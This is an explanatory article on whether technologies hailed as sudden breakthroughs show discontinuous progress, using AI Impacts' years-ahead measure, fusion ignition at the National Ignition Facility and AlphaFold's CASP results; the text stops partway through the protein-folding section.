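# Do technologies described as sudden breakthroughs show discontinuous progress in hindsight?

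## What counts as a jump, and how it is measured

Discontinuous progress is improvement in a technology that comes much faster than expected from its past record. Economists, innovation scholars and forecasters study it, and popular histories of invention tend to present penicillin, Eli Whitney's cotton gin and the atomic bomb as breaks with what came before. Checking such a claim requires a metric, which is a quantity that measures how well the technology performs. It also requires a performance trend, which is the record of the metric's best value over time, along with the line or curve fitted to it.

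A technology's fame is a poor guide to whether progress jumped when it arrived. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports a survey of past technologies by AI Impacts, a research group that works on AI forecasting. Treating syphilis was one of penicillin's main uses, yet neither syphilis cases nor deaths in the United States show a jump, and deaths fell fastest slightly before doctors could have been using the drug widely. Eli Whitney's cotton gin may have been a modest advance on the trend in how much cotton one person could clean in a day. But the data are poor, two obscure earlier gins look like much bigger advances, and American cotton production was rising just as steeply before Whitney's gin as after it.

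The survey also found very large jumps that few people remember. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship designed by Isambard Kingdom Brunel and launched in 1858, seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It lost money for years and later laid telegraph cable. The Paris Gun, which the German army used to shell Paris from 75 miles away in the First World War, fired shells about 25 miles high. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) estimates that this was 227 years ahead of the previous trend in altitude.

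### Five meanings of "sudden"

Part of the mismatch arises because "sudden" can mean five different things, and an event can be sudden in one sense but not the others.

The simplest kind of jump is a sudden, large change in a metric. For example, over roughly a thousand years, explosives went from about half the strength of TNT per unit of weight to about twice its strength. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were around 4,500 times as strong as TNT by the same measure.

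A threshold crossing is the moment a rising quantity passes a value that people care about, whether or not its rise has sped up. Early aeroplanes flew a few hundred feet, and their range did not reach the 1,600 miles or so needed to cross the Atlantic non-stop until 1919. An aircraft with a range of 1,700 miles can make that flight, though it is much the same machine as one that falls short with a range of 1,500. Passing this threshold in range also produced a step in another metric, the speed of the fastest Atlantic passage, because aeroplanes had been getting faster for years before they could fly across.

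A trend can also show a lasting change in growth rate. Land speed records were rising by 1.8 miles per hour a year when jet-propelled cars appeared, and soon afterwards by 164 miles per hour a year. People who followed the sport would have remembered this as a sudden breakthrough, but when AI Impacts compared each record with a single straight-line trend, none was more than ten years ahead. The group found discontinuities only when it split the history into several shorter straight lines, and the largest was 25 years ahead of trend.

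Surprise depends on what observers expected, so a discovery can be surprising without being a large jump in performance. In 1986 physicists found a ceramic that superconducts, or carries current without resistance, at around 30 kelvin. The accepted theory seemed to rule out anything much warmer, and nobody had expected such a material to superconduct at all. The discovery won a Nobel Prize, but Grace judges that it was surprising mostly for theoretical reasons and was not radically above the temperature trend. The large jump came a year later, when a related compound superconducted above 90 kelvin.

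People may adopt a technology quickly even if it works little better than what it replaces. Among patients who took the treatment, penicillin does not appear to have been much more effective against syphilis than the previous drug, but it was far less terrible to take, so patients were more likely to be treated. A famous technology can also spread slowly. People seem to have kept using other ginning methods for at least sixty years after Whitney invented his cotton gin.

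### Years ahead of trend

AI Impacts studied the question because people who think about AI's future disagree about whether its capabilities will jump on the way to human level, and a jump would arguably make advanced AI more surprising, disruptive and dangerous. The frequency of jumps in other technologies gives a base rate, a starting estimate that one can adjust for how AI differs from them.

To compare ships with superconductors the group needed a common unit, and it chose years. A discontinuity, in its usage, is progress far above what extrapolating the past trend predicts, and its size is the number of years by which the progress came early. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the procedure. For a trend that rises in a straight line, the calculation is:

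years ahead = (new − old) / r − t

Here "old" is the last value before the development, "new" is the value the development reached, r is the average yearly gain up to the old value, and t is the number of years between the two values. In the group's example, a metric stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by 2 units a year, and now reaches 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Only five years passed, so the development is 95 years ahead of trend.

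Many technologies improve by a roughly constant percentage each year. Equal ratios then count as equal progress, and logarithms replace the differences:

years ahead = ln(new / old) / g − t

The growth rate g is the average yearly rise in the natural logarithm of the metric. If the metric in the example had been growing at 2 per cent a year, the move from 600 to 800 would equal ln(800/600) / 0.02, or about 14 years of progress, and the development would be only nine years ahead.

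Because t is subtracted, the score is zero if nothing improves for a century and the whole century's expected gain then arrives at once. Uneven progress is common. Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, found that a model of steps separated by waits predicted the performance of 25 technologies better than smooth curves did. Such progress looks jumpy on a graph, but if each step only makes up for the wait before it, none of the steps is a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense.

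The group calls a discontinuity moderate if it is worth 10 to 100 years of past progress and large if it is worth at least 100. It also calls a discontinuity robust if the past trend is clear enough that no plausible continuation of it includes the new point. A researcher judges this without a statistical test. Of the 63 events that produced a moderate or large discontinuity, only ten produced one that was both large and robust.

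Such a filter is useful because chance alone can put a slowly improving technology far ahead of trend on the years-ahead measure. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, modelled the costs of 53 technologies as a random walk with drift: each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a steady amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate instead of cancelling out. Suppose a technology improves by 1 per cent a year, yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 5 per cent, and two data points are sixteen years apart. The accumulated shocks then have a standard deviation of 5 × √16 = 20 per cent, equal to 20 years of progress at the usual rate. About three times in ten, the second point would be more than ten years ahead of trend without any breakthrough.

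### How the answer depends on the analyst's choices

Even with clean data, the result depends a good deal on choices made before the calculation. In an invented example, the record output of a type of machine is 10 units in 1900, 20 in 1910, 40 in 1920 and 80 in 1930. In 1940 someone builds one that produces 640.

Output had been doubling every ten years, so on an exponential trend the eightfold gain is three doublings, or 30 years of progress in ten. This puts the new machine 20 years ahead of the trend, a moderate discontinuity. On a linear trend, the past rate is 70 units in 30 years, so the extra 560 units represent 240 years of progress. This puts the machine 230 years ahead, a large discontinuity. The earlier points curve upwards clearly enough to make the linear trend a poor choice here, but if there were only two of them, they would fit both trends equally well.

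Now suppose an archivist finds two forgotten machines, one that produced 160 units in 1933 and another that produced 320 in 1936. Each record after 1930 is now double the one before. If the analyst recalculates the growth rate at every point, the three machines are about seven, five and three years ahead of trend, which counts as a change in growth rate but not a discontinuity. Gaps in the data can also make a jump look smaller. If the 640-unit machine dates from 1931 but the only surviving mention of it is in a 1940 catalogue, the true jump is 29 years, nine more than the 1940 date implies.

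The choice of metric can matter just as much. If every machine up to 1930 cost the same and the 1940 machine cost four times as much, output per dollar only doubled in those ten years, which is exactly on trend. For cotton gins, AI Impacts lists eight possible metrics, from cotton cleaned per minute in perfect laboratory conditions to the number of injured workers. An analyst who chooses a metric after the event can always construct one that shows a jump.

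The group uses rules of thumb to keep its choices consistent. It assumes a linear or exponential trend unless the data very clearly follow something else, treats a curve that does not bend upwards as linear, and leans towards exponential in ambiguous cases. When progress speeds up, it generally adopts the faster rate only from the third point, so a burst of rapid improvement can count as two discontinuities before the faster rate becomes the expected trend.

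These rules determine how to measure a jump, but they don't always establish what is true, and the result can depend heavily on them, as the *Great Eastern* shows. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) compares the ship with the Royal Navy's largest warships because there was no long record covering all ships. Its tonnage, an old measure of cargo capacity, was 416 years ahead of an exponential trend, and its displacement, the weight of water a ship pushes aside, was 407 years ahead. But warship tonnage had been growing faster than exponentially, and a hyperbola fits it well. That hyperbola goes to infinity around 1869, eleven years after the *Great Eastern* was launched, so no ship of 1858 could have been more than eleven years ahead of it, whatever its size.

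In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Nuño Sempere independently found that the *Great Eastern* held the record for ship length for 41 years. That is a different measure, but it counts against the hyperbola, which predicts ships of unlimited length by 1869. The *Great Eastern* was a jump, but it is much less certain that the jump was as large as four centuries. Sempere also analysed records for travelling round the Earth in two ways, first assuming that travel time falls linearly and then that its logarithm does.

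| Development | Metric | Years ahead on one curve | Years ahead on another |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship tonnage | 416 (exponential) | 11 (hyperbola) |
| Liners and trains, 1870 | Time to circle the Earth | 740 (linear) | 1,986 (logarithmic) |
| Aircraft, 1931 | Time to circle the Earth | 11 (linear) | 40.5 (logarithmic) |
| Yuri Gagarin's orbit, 1961 | Time to circle the Earth | 1 (linear) | 27.5 (logarithmic) |

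On a linear trend, the first human spaceflight came almost exactly on schedule. But the same line, extended a little further, gives negative journey times, which is a fair reason to fit the trend to the logarithm of journey time instead. The 1870 figure is a large discontinuity on either trend, and that agreement matters more than the exact number of years.

### What innovation scholars mean by a discontinuity

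Management and economics have a large literature on discontinuities, most of which starts from the invention instead of the performance curve. In *Radical, Disruptive, Discontinuous and Breakthrough Innovation*, Kovacs, Marullo and colleagues reviewed 2,081 papers that use one or more of those four labels. Of the 100 most cited, 44 did not explicitly define their central term. The rest relied on two ideas, novelty (how non-obvious the invention was when it appeared) and impact (its later effects), but were inconsistent about which labels referred to which idea. Ellinor Ehrnberg had already complained of "great confusion" over the concept in her 1996 doctoral thesis, *Technological Discontinuities and Industrial Dynamics*. She defined a discontinuity as a substantial change in the competences a firm needs to design and make a product, often resulting in a shift in price or performance.

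*When is an invention really radical?* (Dahlin and Behrens, 2005) sets a stricter test, under which a successful radical invention must be novel, be unique and affect later technology. Analysts can check the first two before the product reaches the market, but they can judge its influence only in retrospect. The test picked out 6 of 581 tennis racket patents, including those for the oversized and wide-body rackets, which industry experts also regard as radical. *Which Discoveries Are Paradigm Shifting?* (Ashouri, Hajikhani and colleagues, 2026) ranks American patents by impact, novelty and tendency to make earlier work obsolete. It calibrates the combined score on inventions from the National Inventor Hall of Fame and finds that a patent's weakest dimension determines the result, so even very high impact cannot make up for middling novelty.

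These definitions don't consider how much the new racket improved anyone's play. Conversely, a large step in performance may involve little novelty. Grace suspects that a gun able to fire 25 miles into the air had been feasible for some time before 1918, but that nobody had thought it worth building.

Some innovation scholars define discontinuities by a dramatic advantage in price or performance. Park and Magee (2016), in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling*, reject that approach. They argue that performance improves exponentially over the long run in every field of technology, and that the leaps other authors report come from fast-moving fields where intermediate data points may be missing. They concluded that no known result demonstrated a statistically reliable discontinuity in performance. The archivist's two forgotten machines illustrate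 the problem of missing data, which is serious wherever progress is quick and records are thin. The objection is much weaker when a slow trend ends in a very large step. It is hard to think what data points could be missing between chemical explosives at twice the strength of TNT and the first nuclear weapons at 4,500 times.

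## Crossing a threshold: fusion ignition

On 5 December 2022, physicists at the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser laboratory in California, fired 2.05 megajoules (MJ) of light at a small target and got 3.15 MJ of fusion energy back. No earlier controlled fusion experiment had released more energy than its lasers or heaters put in. The output was less than one kilowatt-hour, but Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which runs NIF, calls ignition "one of the most significant scientific advances of our time" in *The Future of Ignition* (2025).

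Livermore's energy measurements for every shot show that progress did speed up with the celebrated one, but the steepest rise came 16 months earlier, in a shot that released less fusion energy than the laser delivered.

### How laser fusion works

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. The easiest fuel to fuse is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Each reaction produces a neutron and a helium nucleus, called an alpha particle. Nuclei repel each other, so the fuel has to be very hot and dense and hold together long enough for many of them to collide. NIF compresses a tiny amount of fuel so fast that some of it fuses before it flies apart.

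In each shot, 192 laser beams enter the hohlraum, a metal cylinder about one centimetre long, through holes at its ends. The beams heat the walls, which emit X-rays that vaporise the surface of a two-millimetre diamond capsule at the cylinder's centre. As the surface blasts outwards, the rest of the capsule accelerates inwards to about 400 kilometres a second. The frozen fuel inside shrinks to about a thirty-fifth of its original radius. Elizabeth Grace (2026), in *Inertial Fusion Energy*, compares this to squeezing a basketball down to a pea in a millionth of a second while keeping it round. Fusion begins in a small hot spot at the centre of the fuel and spreads into the colder fuel around it if the spot gets hot enough.

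Scientific gain is the fusion energy a shot releases divided by the laser energy that reaches the target. For the December 2022 shot, it was 3.15 MJ / 2.05 MJ, or about 1.5. This ratio leaves out most of the energy the facility uses. According to Elizabeth Grace, NIF drew 322 MJ of electricity to make the 2.05 MJ of laser light. About 0.25 MJ of the laser energy reached the capsule, and only about 0.02 MJ reached the fuel.

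### Why small improvements can multiply the yield

Alpha particles carry a fifth of the fusion energy, and a dense hot spot stops most of them before they escape. They heat the hot spot, which makes the fuel fuse faster and produces more alpha particles. Meanwhile the fuel loses heat in several ways. Abu-Shawareb, Acree, Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Lawson Criterion for Ignition Exceeded in an Inertial Fusion Experiment*, write the balance for each gram of fuel roughly as follows:

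heat capacity × rate of temperature rise = alpha heating − X-ray losses − conduction losses − work done in expanding

While the capsule is imploding, the last term works in reverse and compression heats the fuel. Once the fuel rebounds, expansion cools it.

The yield rises steeply because alpha heating increases much faster with temperature than X-ray losses do. At about 5 kiloelectronvolts (keV), or 58 million kelvin, the fusion rate grows with roughly the 3.4th power of temperature, while X-ray losses grow only with its square root. If the hot spot is 10 per cent hotter, alpha heating goes up by 38 per cent and X-ray losses by 5 per cent. Ignition is the point at which alpha heating exceeds all losses combined for long enough that the temperature runs away. This takes tens of trillionths of a second. The feedback resembles a nuclear chain reaction sustained by heat instead of neutrons,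 and it stops when the fuel blows apart.

Near that point a modest change in the target can therefore multiply the output. Between February and August 2021 the NIF team kept the laser energy almost constant, at 1.93 and 1.92 MJ. It narrowed the holes through which the beams enter the hohlraum, so that less radiation leaked out, and used the energy saved to keep the laser at peak power for longer. It also used a capsule with far fewer defects, filled through a glass tube two micrometres wide instead of five. The pressure in the hot spot rose by about 60 per cent and its temperature nearly doubled. The yield rose eightfold, to more than twice what the team expected. The August shot burned 1.9 per cent of its fuel, up from less than 0.3 per cent in earlier shots.

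### NIF's record

*Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) tabulates the results of the leading fusion experiments. The table below tracks NIF's record yield using the paper's figures and Livermore's more exact ones for some of the later shots.

| Date | Fusion yield | Gain | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | 17 kJ | 0.01 | |
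| August 2017 | 53 kJ | 0.03 | 3.1 |
| November 2019 | 56 kJ | 0.03 | 1.1 |
| February 2021 | 170 kJ | 0.09 | 3.0 |
| August 2021 | 1.3 MJ | 0.69 | 7.6 |
| December 2022 | 3.15 MJ | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| July 2023 | 3.88 MJ | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| February 2024 | 5.2 MJ | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| April 2025 | 8.6 MJ | 4.13 | 1.7 |

Abu-Shawareb and colleagues give slightly higher figures for August 2021, 1.37 MJ and a gain of 0.72.

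NIF's first shots with a full layer of fuel, in 2011 and 2012, produced at most 2.5 kJ, because the laser light interacted badly with the gas in the hohlraum and the capsules imploded unevenly. Physicists then strengthened the opening part of the laser pulse, which made the implosion more stable and eventually raised the yield to about 25 kJ. Next, they switched from plastic capsules to diamond ones, which needed shorter pulses. This meant the hohlraum could hold less gas, so the target absorbed 98 per cent of the laser energy, up from 80 per cent, and the yield rose to about 55 kJ. Larger diamond capsules in a more efficient hohlraum raised it to 170 kJ.

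After August 2021 the team tried to repeat its success, but near-identical shots gave only a third to a half of the yield, or roughly 0.4 to 0.65 MJ. Such failures are expected close to ignition, where the feedback that multiplies small improvements also multiplies small flaws. Elizabeth Grace identifies microscopic imperfections in the capsule as the main cause of lost performance. But even the weakest repeats produced over twice as much energy as the February 2021 record, and in September 2022 a shot with slightly more laser energy reached 1.2 MJ, a gain of 0.59. The advance was real, though the August shot's yield was probably higher partly because its capsule was unusually good.

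For the December 2022 shot the team raised the laser energy by about 7 per cent and used a thicker capsule, which was heavier and more stable. When it repeated the experiment the following July with a better-made capsule, the yield rose to 3.88 MJ. The April 2025 record of 8.6 MJ also came from a repeat. The same improved design had produced 5.0 MJ that February, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory attributes the increase to a higher-quality target and better laser delivery.

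Much of this improvement was in manufacturing. AIP's *A look back at over a decade of inertial confinement fusion experiments* (2026) summarises a review by John Lindl and colleagues at NIF, who consider two changes central to the higher yields: better capsules and the increase in laser energy from 1.9 to 2.2 MJ. They also credit better modelling, detailed three-dimensional simulations and new diagnostic instruments. In Brunton's *National Ignition Facility Update* (2026), NIF's director links the two highest gains to a new way of distributing tungsten through the diamond shell. The tungsten shields the fuel from X-rays that would heat it too early. Earlier capsules concentrated it in one buried layer, which made the shell more likely to mix with the fuel. The new capsules vary the concentration gradually.

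The record yield was still 8.6 MJ in March 2026 (Evangelista 2026, *NIF and JLF User Groups Celebrate Milestones and New Capabilities*). Later in 2025, two shots had produced 2.4 and 3.6 MJ, but the first tested a modified hohlraum with windows and the second exposed plutonium samples to neutrons. Debris had damaged the laser's optics, and Brunton reports that laser energy is temporarily capped at 1.9 MJ while engineers refurbish the worst beamlines. An upgrade to 2.6 MJ of laser energy, due in 2032 if funding holds, should allow yields above 30 MJ.

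### How far ahead of trend were the two shots?

The figures below are from a new calculation using Wurzel and Hsu's data, not one published by them or AI Impacts. The calculation uses the years-ahead formula for exponential trends because NIF's yield had grown nearly 70-fold in roughly the nine years before August 2021.

The record yield rose tenfold from November 2013 to February 2021, doubling about every 2.2 years. The August 2021 shot raised it by almost three more doublings, which would have taken 6.4 years at that rate. It came only six months after the previous record, so it was about six years ahead of trend. However, the February 2021 record was itself a threefold rise and could reasonably count as part of the acceleration. Up to November 2019 the yield had been doubling only every 3.5 years, and at that rate the August shot was about ten years ahead.

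| Shot | Years ahead, using the 2013–2021 rate | Years ahead, using the 2013–2019 rate |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | 6 | 10 |
| December 2022 | 1 | 3 |
| April 2025 | 0 | 1 |

The celebrated shot was only one to three years ahead. If the growth rate includes the August leap, it was almost exactly on trend.

The August 2021 shot's lead over the earlier trend is therefore at or just below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity, and reasonable choices of method could put it on either side of that threshold. Counting the February and August records as one event puts them about 14 years ahead of the trend. Starting the trend from the 2.5 kJ of 2011–12 instead makes past progress look faster and reduces the August lead to about four years. The lead also depends on luck, since the August shot would have been four to six years ahead if it had produced 0.65 MJ, like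 the best of its near repeats.

A linear trend would put both shots much further ahead, but it fits poorly because the yield went from 2.5 to 17 to 53 to 170 kJ. It would also make almost any shot in the megajoule range look like a historic leap. From 2013 to February 2021 the yield rose by an average of 21 kJ a year. Measured against that line, the August 2021 shot would be over 50 years ahead and the December 2022 shot over 80, making December 2022 the larger jump instead of August 2021.

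The growth rate also shows little sign of a lasting change. From August 2021 to April 2025 the yield doubled about every 1.3 years, compared with every 2.2 years in the earlier period starting in 2013. But the first gains, from 2.5 kJ, were also rapid, and including them shortens the doubling time before ignition to about a year and a half.

The December 2022 shot looks more impressive if the metric is the highest gain of any fusion experiment. Until 2021, tokamaks, which use magnetic fields to hold fuel in a doughnut-shaped chamber, held that record. The European tokamak JET reached a gain of 0.12 in 1991, the American TFTR reached 0.28 in 1994, and JET reached 0.63 in 1997. That record stood for almost 24 years, until NIF reached 0.69 in August 2021. Measured against the average growth from 1991 to August 2021, the December 2022 shot was about 12 years ahead on an exponential trend and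 41 years ahead on a linear one, which is a moderate discontinuity in either case.

Most of that lead comes from the long pause. If gain had kept growing as it did from 1991 to 1997, it would have reached 1.5 by about 2001, so by that measure the December shot was more than twenty years late. The pause made the average growth rate very low, and any further step looks large against a low rate. The pause doesn't mean that fusion research had stalled, since Wurzel and Hsu note that JET's later campaigns did not aim for records in gain. The metric is also slightly inconsistent, because it compares power for tokamaks and energy for lasers.

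NIF's gain rose from 0.01 in 2013 to 0.09 in February 2021, while the world record for gain stayed the same. This is a precursor trend, a steadily improving quantity that does not affect the record until it overtakes it. The record was flat for two decades and then more than doubled in 16 months, whereas NIF's yield grew for a decade, leapt in August 2021 and rose by a fairly ordinary amount in December 2022.

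Nuclear News' *National Ignition Facility experiment achieves record-breaking yield* (2021) reported that the August shot produced 25 times the 2018 record yield. But the December shot, which took the gain past 1, became more famous.

### Why another standard measure missed the jump

Fusion researchers often track the triple product, which is the density of the fuel multiplied by its temperature and by the time it holds together. It lets them compare machines that work in very different ways. A tokamak holds extremely thin fuel for seconds, while NIF holds extremely dense fuel for about a ten-billionth of a second. Elizabeth Grace gives the requirement for deuterium and tritium as roughly 5 × 10²¹ keV seconds per cubic metre, though the exact value depends on temperature and the type of machine.

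The August 2021 shot did not set a record on this metric. It scored slightly below a NIF shot from August 2017 that released about a twenty-fifth as much energy.

| | August 2017 | August 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature (keV) | 4.5 | 10.9 |
| Density × time (10²¹ s/m³) | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| Triple product (10²¹ keV s/m³) | 17 | 16 |
| Duration of the burn (trillionths of a second) | 154 | 89 |
| Fusion yield | 53 kJ | 1.3 MJ |

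Ignition itself held down the triple product, because the burst of heat makes the fuel fly apart sooner, shortening the confinement time even as the yield rises sharply. The triple product also treats its three factors as interchangeable, but Wurzel and Hsu warn that temperature is not. Fuel at 10 keV needs a smaller triple product to ignite than fuel at 4 keV, so the hotter shot could ignite with a slightly lower triple product than the cooler one that failed. The best shots after August 2021 have even lower triple products, so Wurzel and Hsu stop using the metric for NIF after that date.

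The triple product is a good measure of how close an experiment is to igniting, but it does not predict well what happens afterwards. It rose by about half between the best NIF shots of 2014 and 2017, but this increase did not indicate that a later shot with much the same value would multiply the yield.

### Is ignition a real threshold?

One might reply that ignition is a physical threshold rather than a convention, because above it the fuel heats itself instead of fizzling out. On this view, the December 2022 shot deserved its fame whatever the trend shows.

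The physics in this reply is sound, but it applies to the August 2021 shot, not the December 2022 one. "Ignition" has two definitions. The older one, from the British physicist John Lawson's work in the 1950s, requires the power from self-heating to exceed all power losses. Abu-Shawareb and colleagues tested the August 2021 shot against nine formulations of this criterion and found that it met them all. In 1997, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences instead defined ignition as a gain above 1, which NIF achieved in December 2022. Abu-Shawareb and colleagues point out that this second definition has nothing to do with the physics of alpha heating.

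Whether a shot reaches a gain of 1 depends on which energy counts as the input. The August 2021 yield was about 76 times the energy that reached the fuel and 5.8 times the X-ray energy that the capsule absorbed, but only 0.72 times the laser energy. In 2014, physicists had already reported shots that released more energy than the fuel received. If the input is the electricity that NIF draws, even the December 2022 shot had a gain of only 0.01. NIF therefore "broke even" by 2014, in 2021, in 2022 or not yet, depending on the input chosen. Laser energy is a sensible choice because it measures what the target received, but the fuel does not behave differently when the ratio passes 1.

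The physical threshold is also less sharp than the word suggests. One of the nine criteria already classed the February and March 2021 shots as ignited. Some of the others correspond to slightly different amounts of self-heating, between about 16 and 32 times the yield that compression alone would produce. The yields of the disappointing repeats also fill much of the gap between 0.17 and 1.3 MJ. With a sharp threshold, one would expect few shots in that range, so NIF's results look more like a very steep but continuous rise.

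A steep slope still matters because it explains how changes that Abu-Shawareb and colleagues call relatively modest could produce an eightfold rise, and it is the best reason to expect any jump in this technology. In August 2021, it produced a lead of six to ten years over an exponential trend.

### What forecasters expected

Physicists knew decades in advance that fusion yield would rise steeply near ignition, but they misjudged where the rise would occur. According to *Cloud and Microjet Mix* (2022), a preprint on why NIF's yields fell short, designers predicted more than 5 MJ for seven of the eight designs that the laboratory originally considered. The best shot of 2011–12 produced about a two-thousandth of that. Even for the August 2021 target, one calculation in the preprint gives 13.9 MJ, about ten times the measured yield.

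An older forecast, from a 1990 study, did somewhat better. It estimated how gain should rise with laser energy and gave confidence bands. *Affordable, manageable, practical, and scalable (AMPS) high-yield and high-gain inertial fusion* (2025) plots NIF's results against this forecast. The early plastic capsules fell below the 95 per cent band, and the biggest improvement came later, with the larger diamond capsules.

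After the early failures, opinion went from too optimistic to too pessimistic. According to *Introduction to Fusion Ignition Principles* (2024), industry experts and US Department of Energy reports concluded after 2014 that NIF could not achieve gain with its existing equipment. *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics*, a July 2022 preprint, cites estimates that a laser would need to deliver about 5 to 10 MJ for fusion to release more energy than the laser put in. Some of those estimates may predate the August 2021 shot. NIF achieved this with 2.05 MJ five months after the preprint appeared.

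Livermore's own modellers were much closer. The laboratory's director, Kim Budil, said at the press conference announcing the December result that predictions before the shot had given a better than 50 per cent chance of a gain above 1, according to FedScoop's *Machine-learning models predicted ignition in fusion breakthrough experiment*. The abstract of a talk at Imperial College London dates the forecast to a week before the shot and puts the probability at around 50 per cent, far higher than for any previous design. The modellers combined large sets of simulations with machine learning and data from past shots. Livermore's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition* says that the result was not a complete surprise to the laboratory's scientists.

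Spears, Brandon and colleagues later published the formal account in *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (2025). By then the probability was 74 per cent, according to Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success*. That fits Budil's "better than 50%" but not "around 50 per cent", and all of these accounts date from after the shot, so the lower figure is safer to use. Even a roughly even chance was a striking forecast for something that published estimates had placed beyond NIF's reach that summer. The modellers also had an advantage over the forecasters of the previous decade, because their data included a past shot that had ignited.

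## A leap on a bounded score: protein structure prediction

Protein structure predictions are usually measured by a score that stops at 100, whereas a fusion shot can always release more energy than the one before it. In November 2020 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, scored 92.4 with AlphaFold 2. Scientific American's *DeepMind's AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures* described the result as a "gargantuan leap". In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaFold* (2020), the Nobel laureate Venki Ramakrishnan says that the advance came "decades before many people in the field would have predicted".

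AlphaFold 2 arrived early, but estimates of how early range from one year to more than a century, depending on which past results define the trend and how the analyst treats the score's upper limit.

### The contest and its score

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the sequence of amino acids fairly easily, but finding the shape takes experiments with X-rays, electron microscopes or magnetic resonance, which can last for years. In 1972 the chemist Christian Anfinsen proposed that the sequence alone should determine the shape, so in principle a computer could work out the shape from the sequence. It could not try every possible shape, because a typical protein has something like 10³⁰⁰ of them.

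Since 1994 research groups have tested their methods every two years in CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. The organisers collect proteins whose structures experimenters have just found, or are about to find, but have not made public. They send out the sequences, and groups typically have three weeks to return their models. Independent assessors then compare each model with the experimental structure. Groups cannot tune their methods to unpublished structures, so CASP's record of progress is more reliable than most histories of technology.

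The main score is GDT_TS, short for global distance test, total score. An assessor's software lays the model over the real structure and measures how far one carbon atom in each amino acid is from its true position. It counts the percentage of these atoms within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre) and averages the four percentages:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

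According to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, a score of about 20 indicates a largely random model. In the organisers' overview of the 2020 round, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) explain that a model scoring above 50 usually has the right overall fold. John Moult, who co-founded the contest, informally considers a score of about 90 competitive with experiment.

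Some targets are much easier than others. If a protein has a relative whose structure is known, researchers can use that structure as a template and adjust it. The hard targets, which CASP calls free modelling, have no detectable relative with a known structure. The table keeps the hard targets separate because otherwise a larger share of easy targets would look like progress.

| Year | Hard targets: best group's median | Hard targets: average of best models from any group | All targets: best group's median |
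|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | | | 47 |
| 2002 | | | about 60 |
| 2016 | about 40 | 52.9 | about 60 |
| 2018 | under 60 | 65.7 | |
| 2020 | 87.0 | about 85 | 92.4 |

The hard-target medians come from AIhub's *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (2020), and the 2016 and 2018 averages come from CASP's record of progress. The all-target figures before 2020 come from Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition*, which reports that the best median rose to around 60 by 2002 and then stagnated.

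The best results on hard targets also barely moved for roughly ten years before 2012, according to Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who competed in the 2018 round (*AlphaFold @ CASP13*, 2018). But some of the flatness may come from the contest itself. *Evaluation of template-based modeling in CASP13* points out that the proteins are different every time and have tended to get larger. Assessors also split a protein into parts partly according to whether anyone managed to predict how the parts fit together, so better predictions can lead to harder tests. By CASP's own account, accuracy on targets with templates improved more between 2014 and 2016 than in the preceding ten years, which is hard to reconcile with an all-target median that stayed at 60.

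### What was improving before AlphaFold

Experimenters had been adding protein structures to a public database for decades, and by 2020 it held about 170,000. Known protein sequences had grown far faster, to 180 million. These sequences turned out to contain information about shape, because comparing related proteins across species shows which mutations occur together.

Oxford Protein Informatics Group's *CASP14* gives the example of a negatively charged amino acid that touches a positively charged one far away along the chain. If a mutation makes the first one positive, the two repel each other, and evolution favours a second mutation that makes its partner negative. A researcher who lines up thousands of related sequences and sees two positions changing together can guess that they are in contact. With enough contacts, software can work out the fold.

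According to CASP, the best group's contact predictions were right 27 per cent of the time in 2014, 47 per cent in 2016 and 70 per cent in 2018. This improvement was a precursor to the leap in structure scores. Contact prediction hardly affected the scores for hard targets in 2014, since most of those proteins had too few known relatives for the method to work, and its power became obvious only in 2016.

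Deep learning came into use at about the same time. In 2016 Jinbo Xu's group used a neural network to judge all the pairs of positions together instead of one at a time. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* describes a move from physics-based models to deep learning in the two contests before its publication, but leaves out the years of work on co-evolution that made the move possible.

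DeepMind entered CASP for the first time in 2018 and won. For each pair of amino acids, its first AlphaFold predicted the probability of each of a range of distances, not just whether the pair touched. It then turned these probabilities into a smooth energy function and adjusted the chain to lower its energy until it settled. Xu had independently predicted distances and published a preprint a few weeks before the results, but his method kept only the most likely distance for each pair. AlQuraishi guessed that about half of AlphaFold's improvement came from such simple ideas and half from sophisticated engineering of the network.

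AlphaFold 2 was a new design, "entirely different" from the 2018 system according to the DeepMind team's account, *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021). Earlier systems reduced the aligned sequences to statistics about pairs of positions, predicted distances from those statistics, and passed the distances to a separate folding program. AlphaFold 2 took the aligned sequences directly as input and produced the positions of the atoms, so training could adjust every part of the network to improve the final shape. It also refined its output by feeding it back through the network several times.

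Anyone watching contact prediction for signs of another leap would have been misled, because its accuracy did not noticeably rise between 2018 and 2020.

### An expert's forecast, two years before

AlQuraishi compared the first AlphaFold's gain with the average improvement per CASP round between 2012 and 2016. He found that AlphaFold's gain was about 1.8 times that average, or "roughly two CASPs in one". The runner-up's gain was almost exactly the average.

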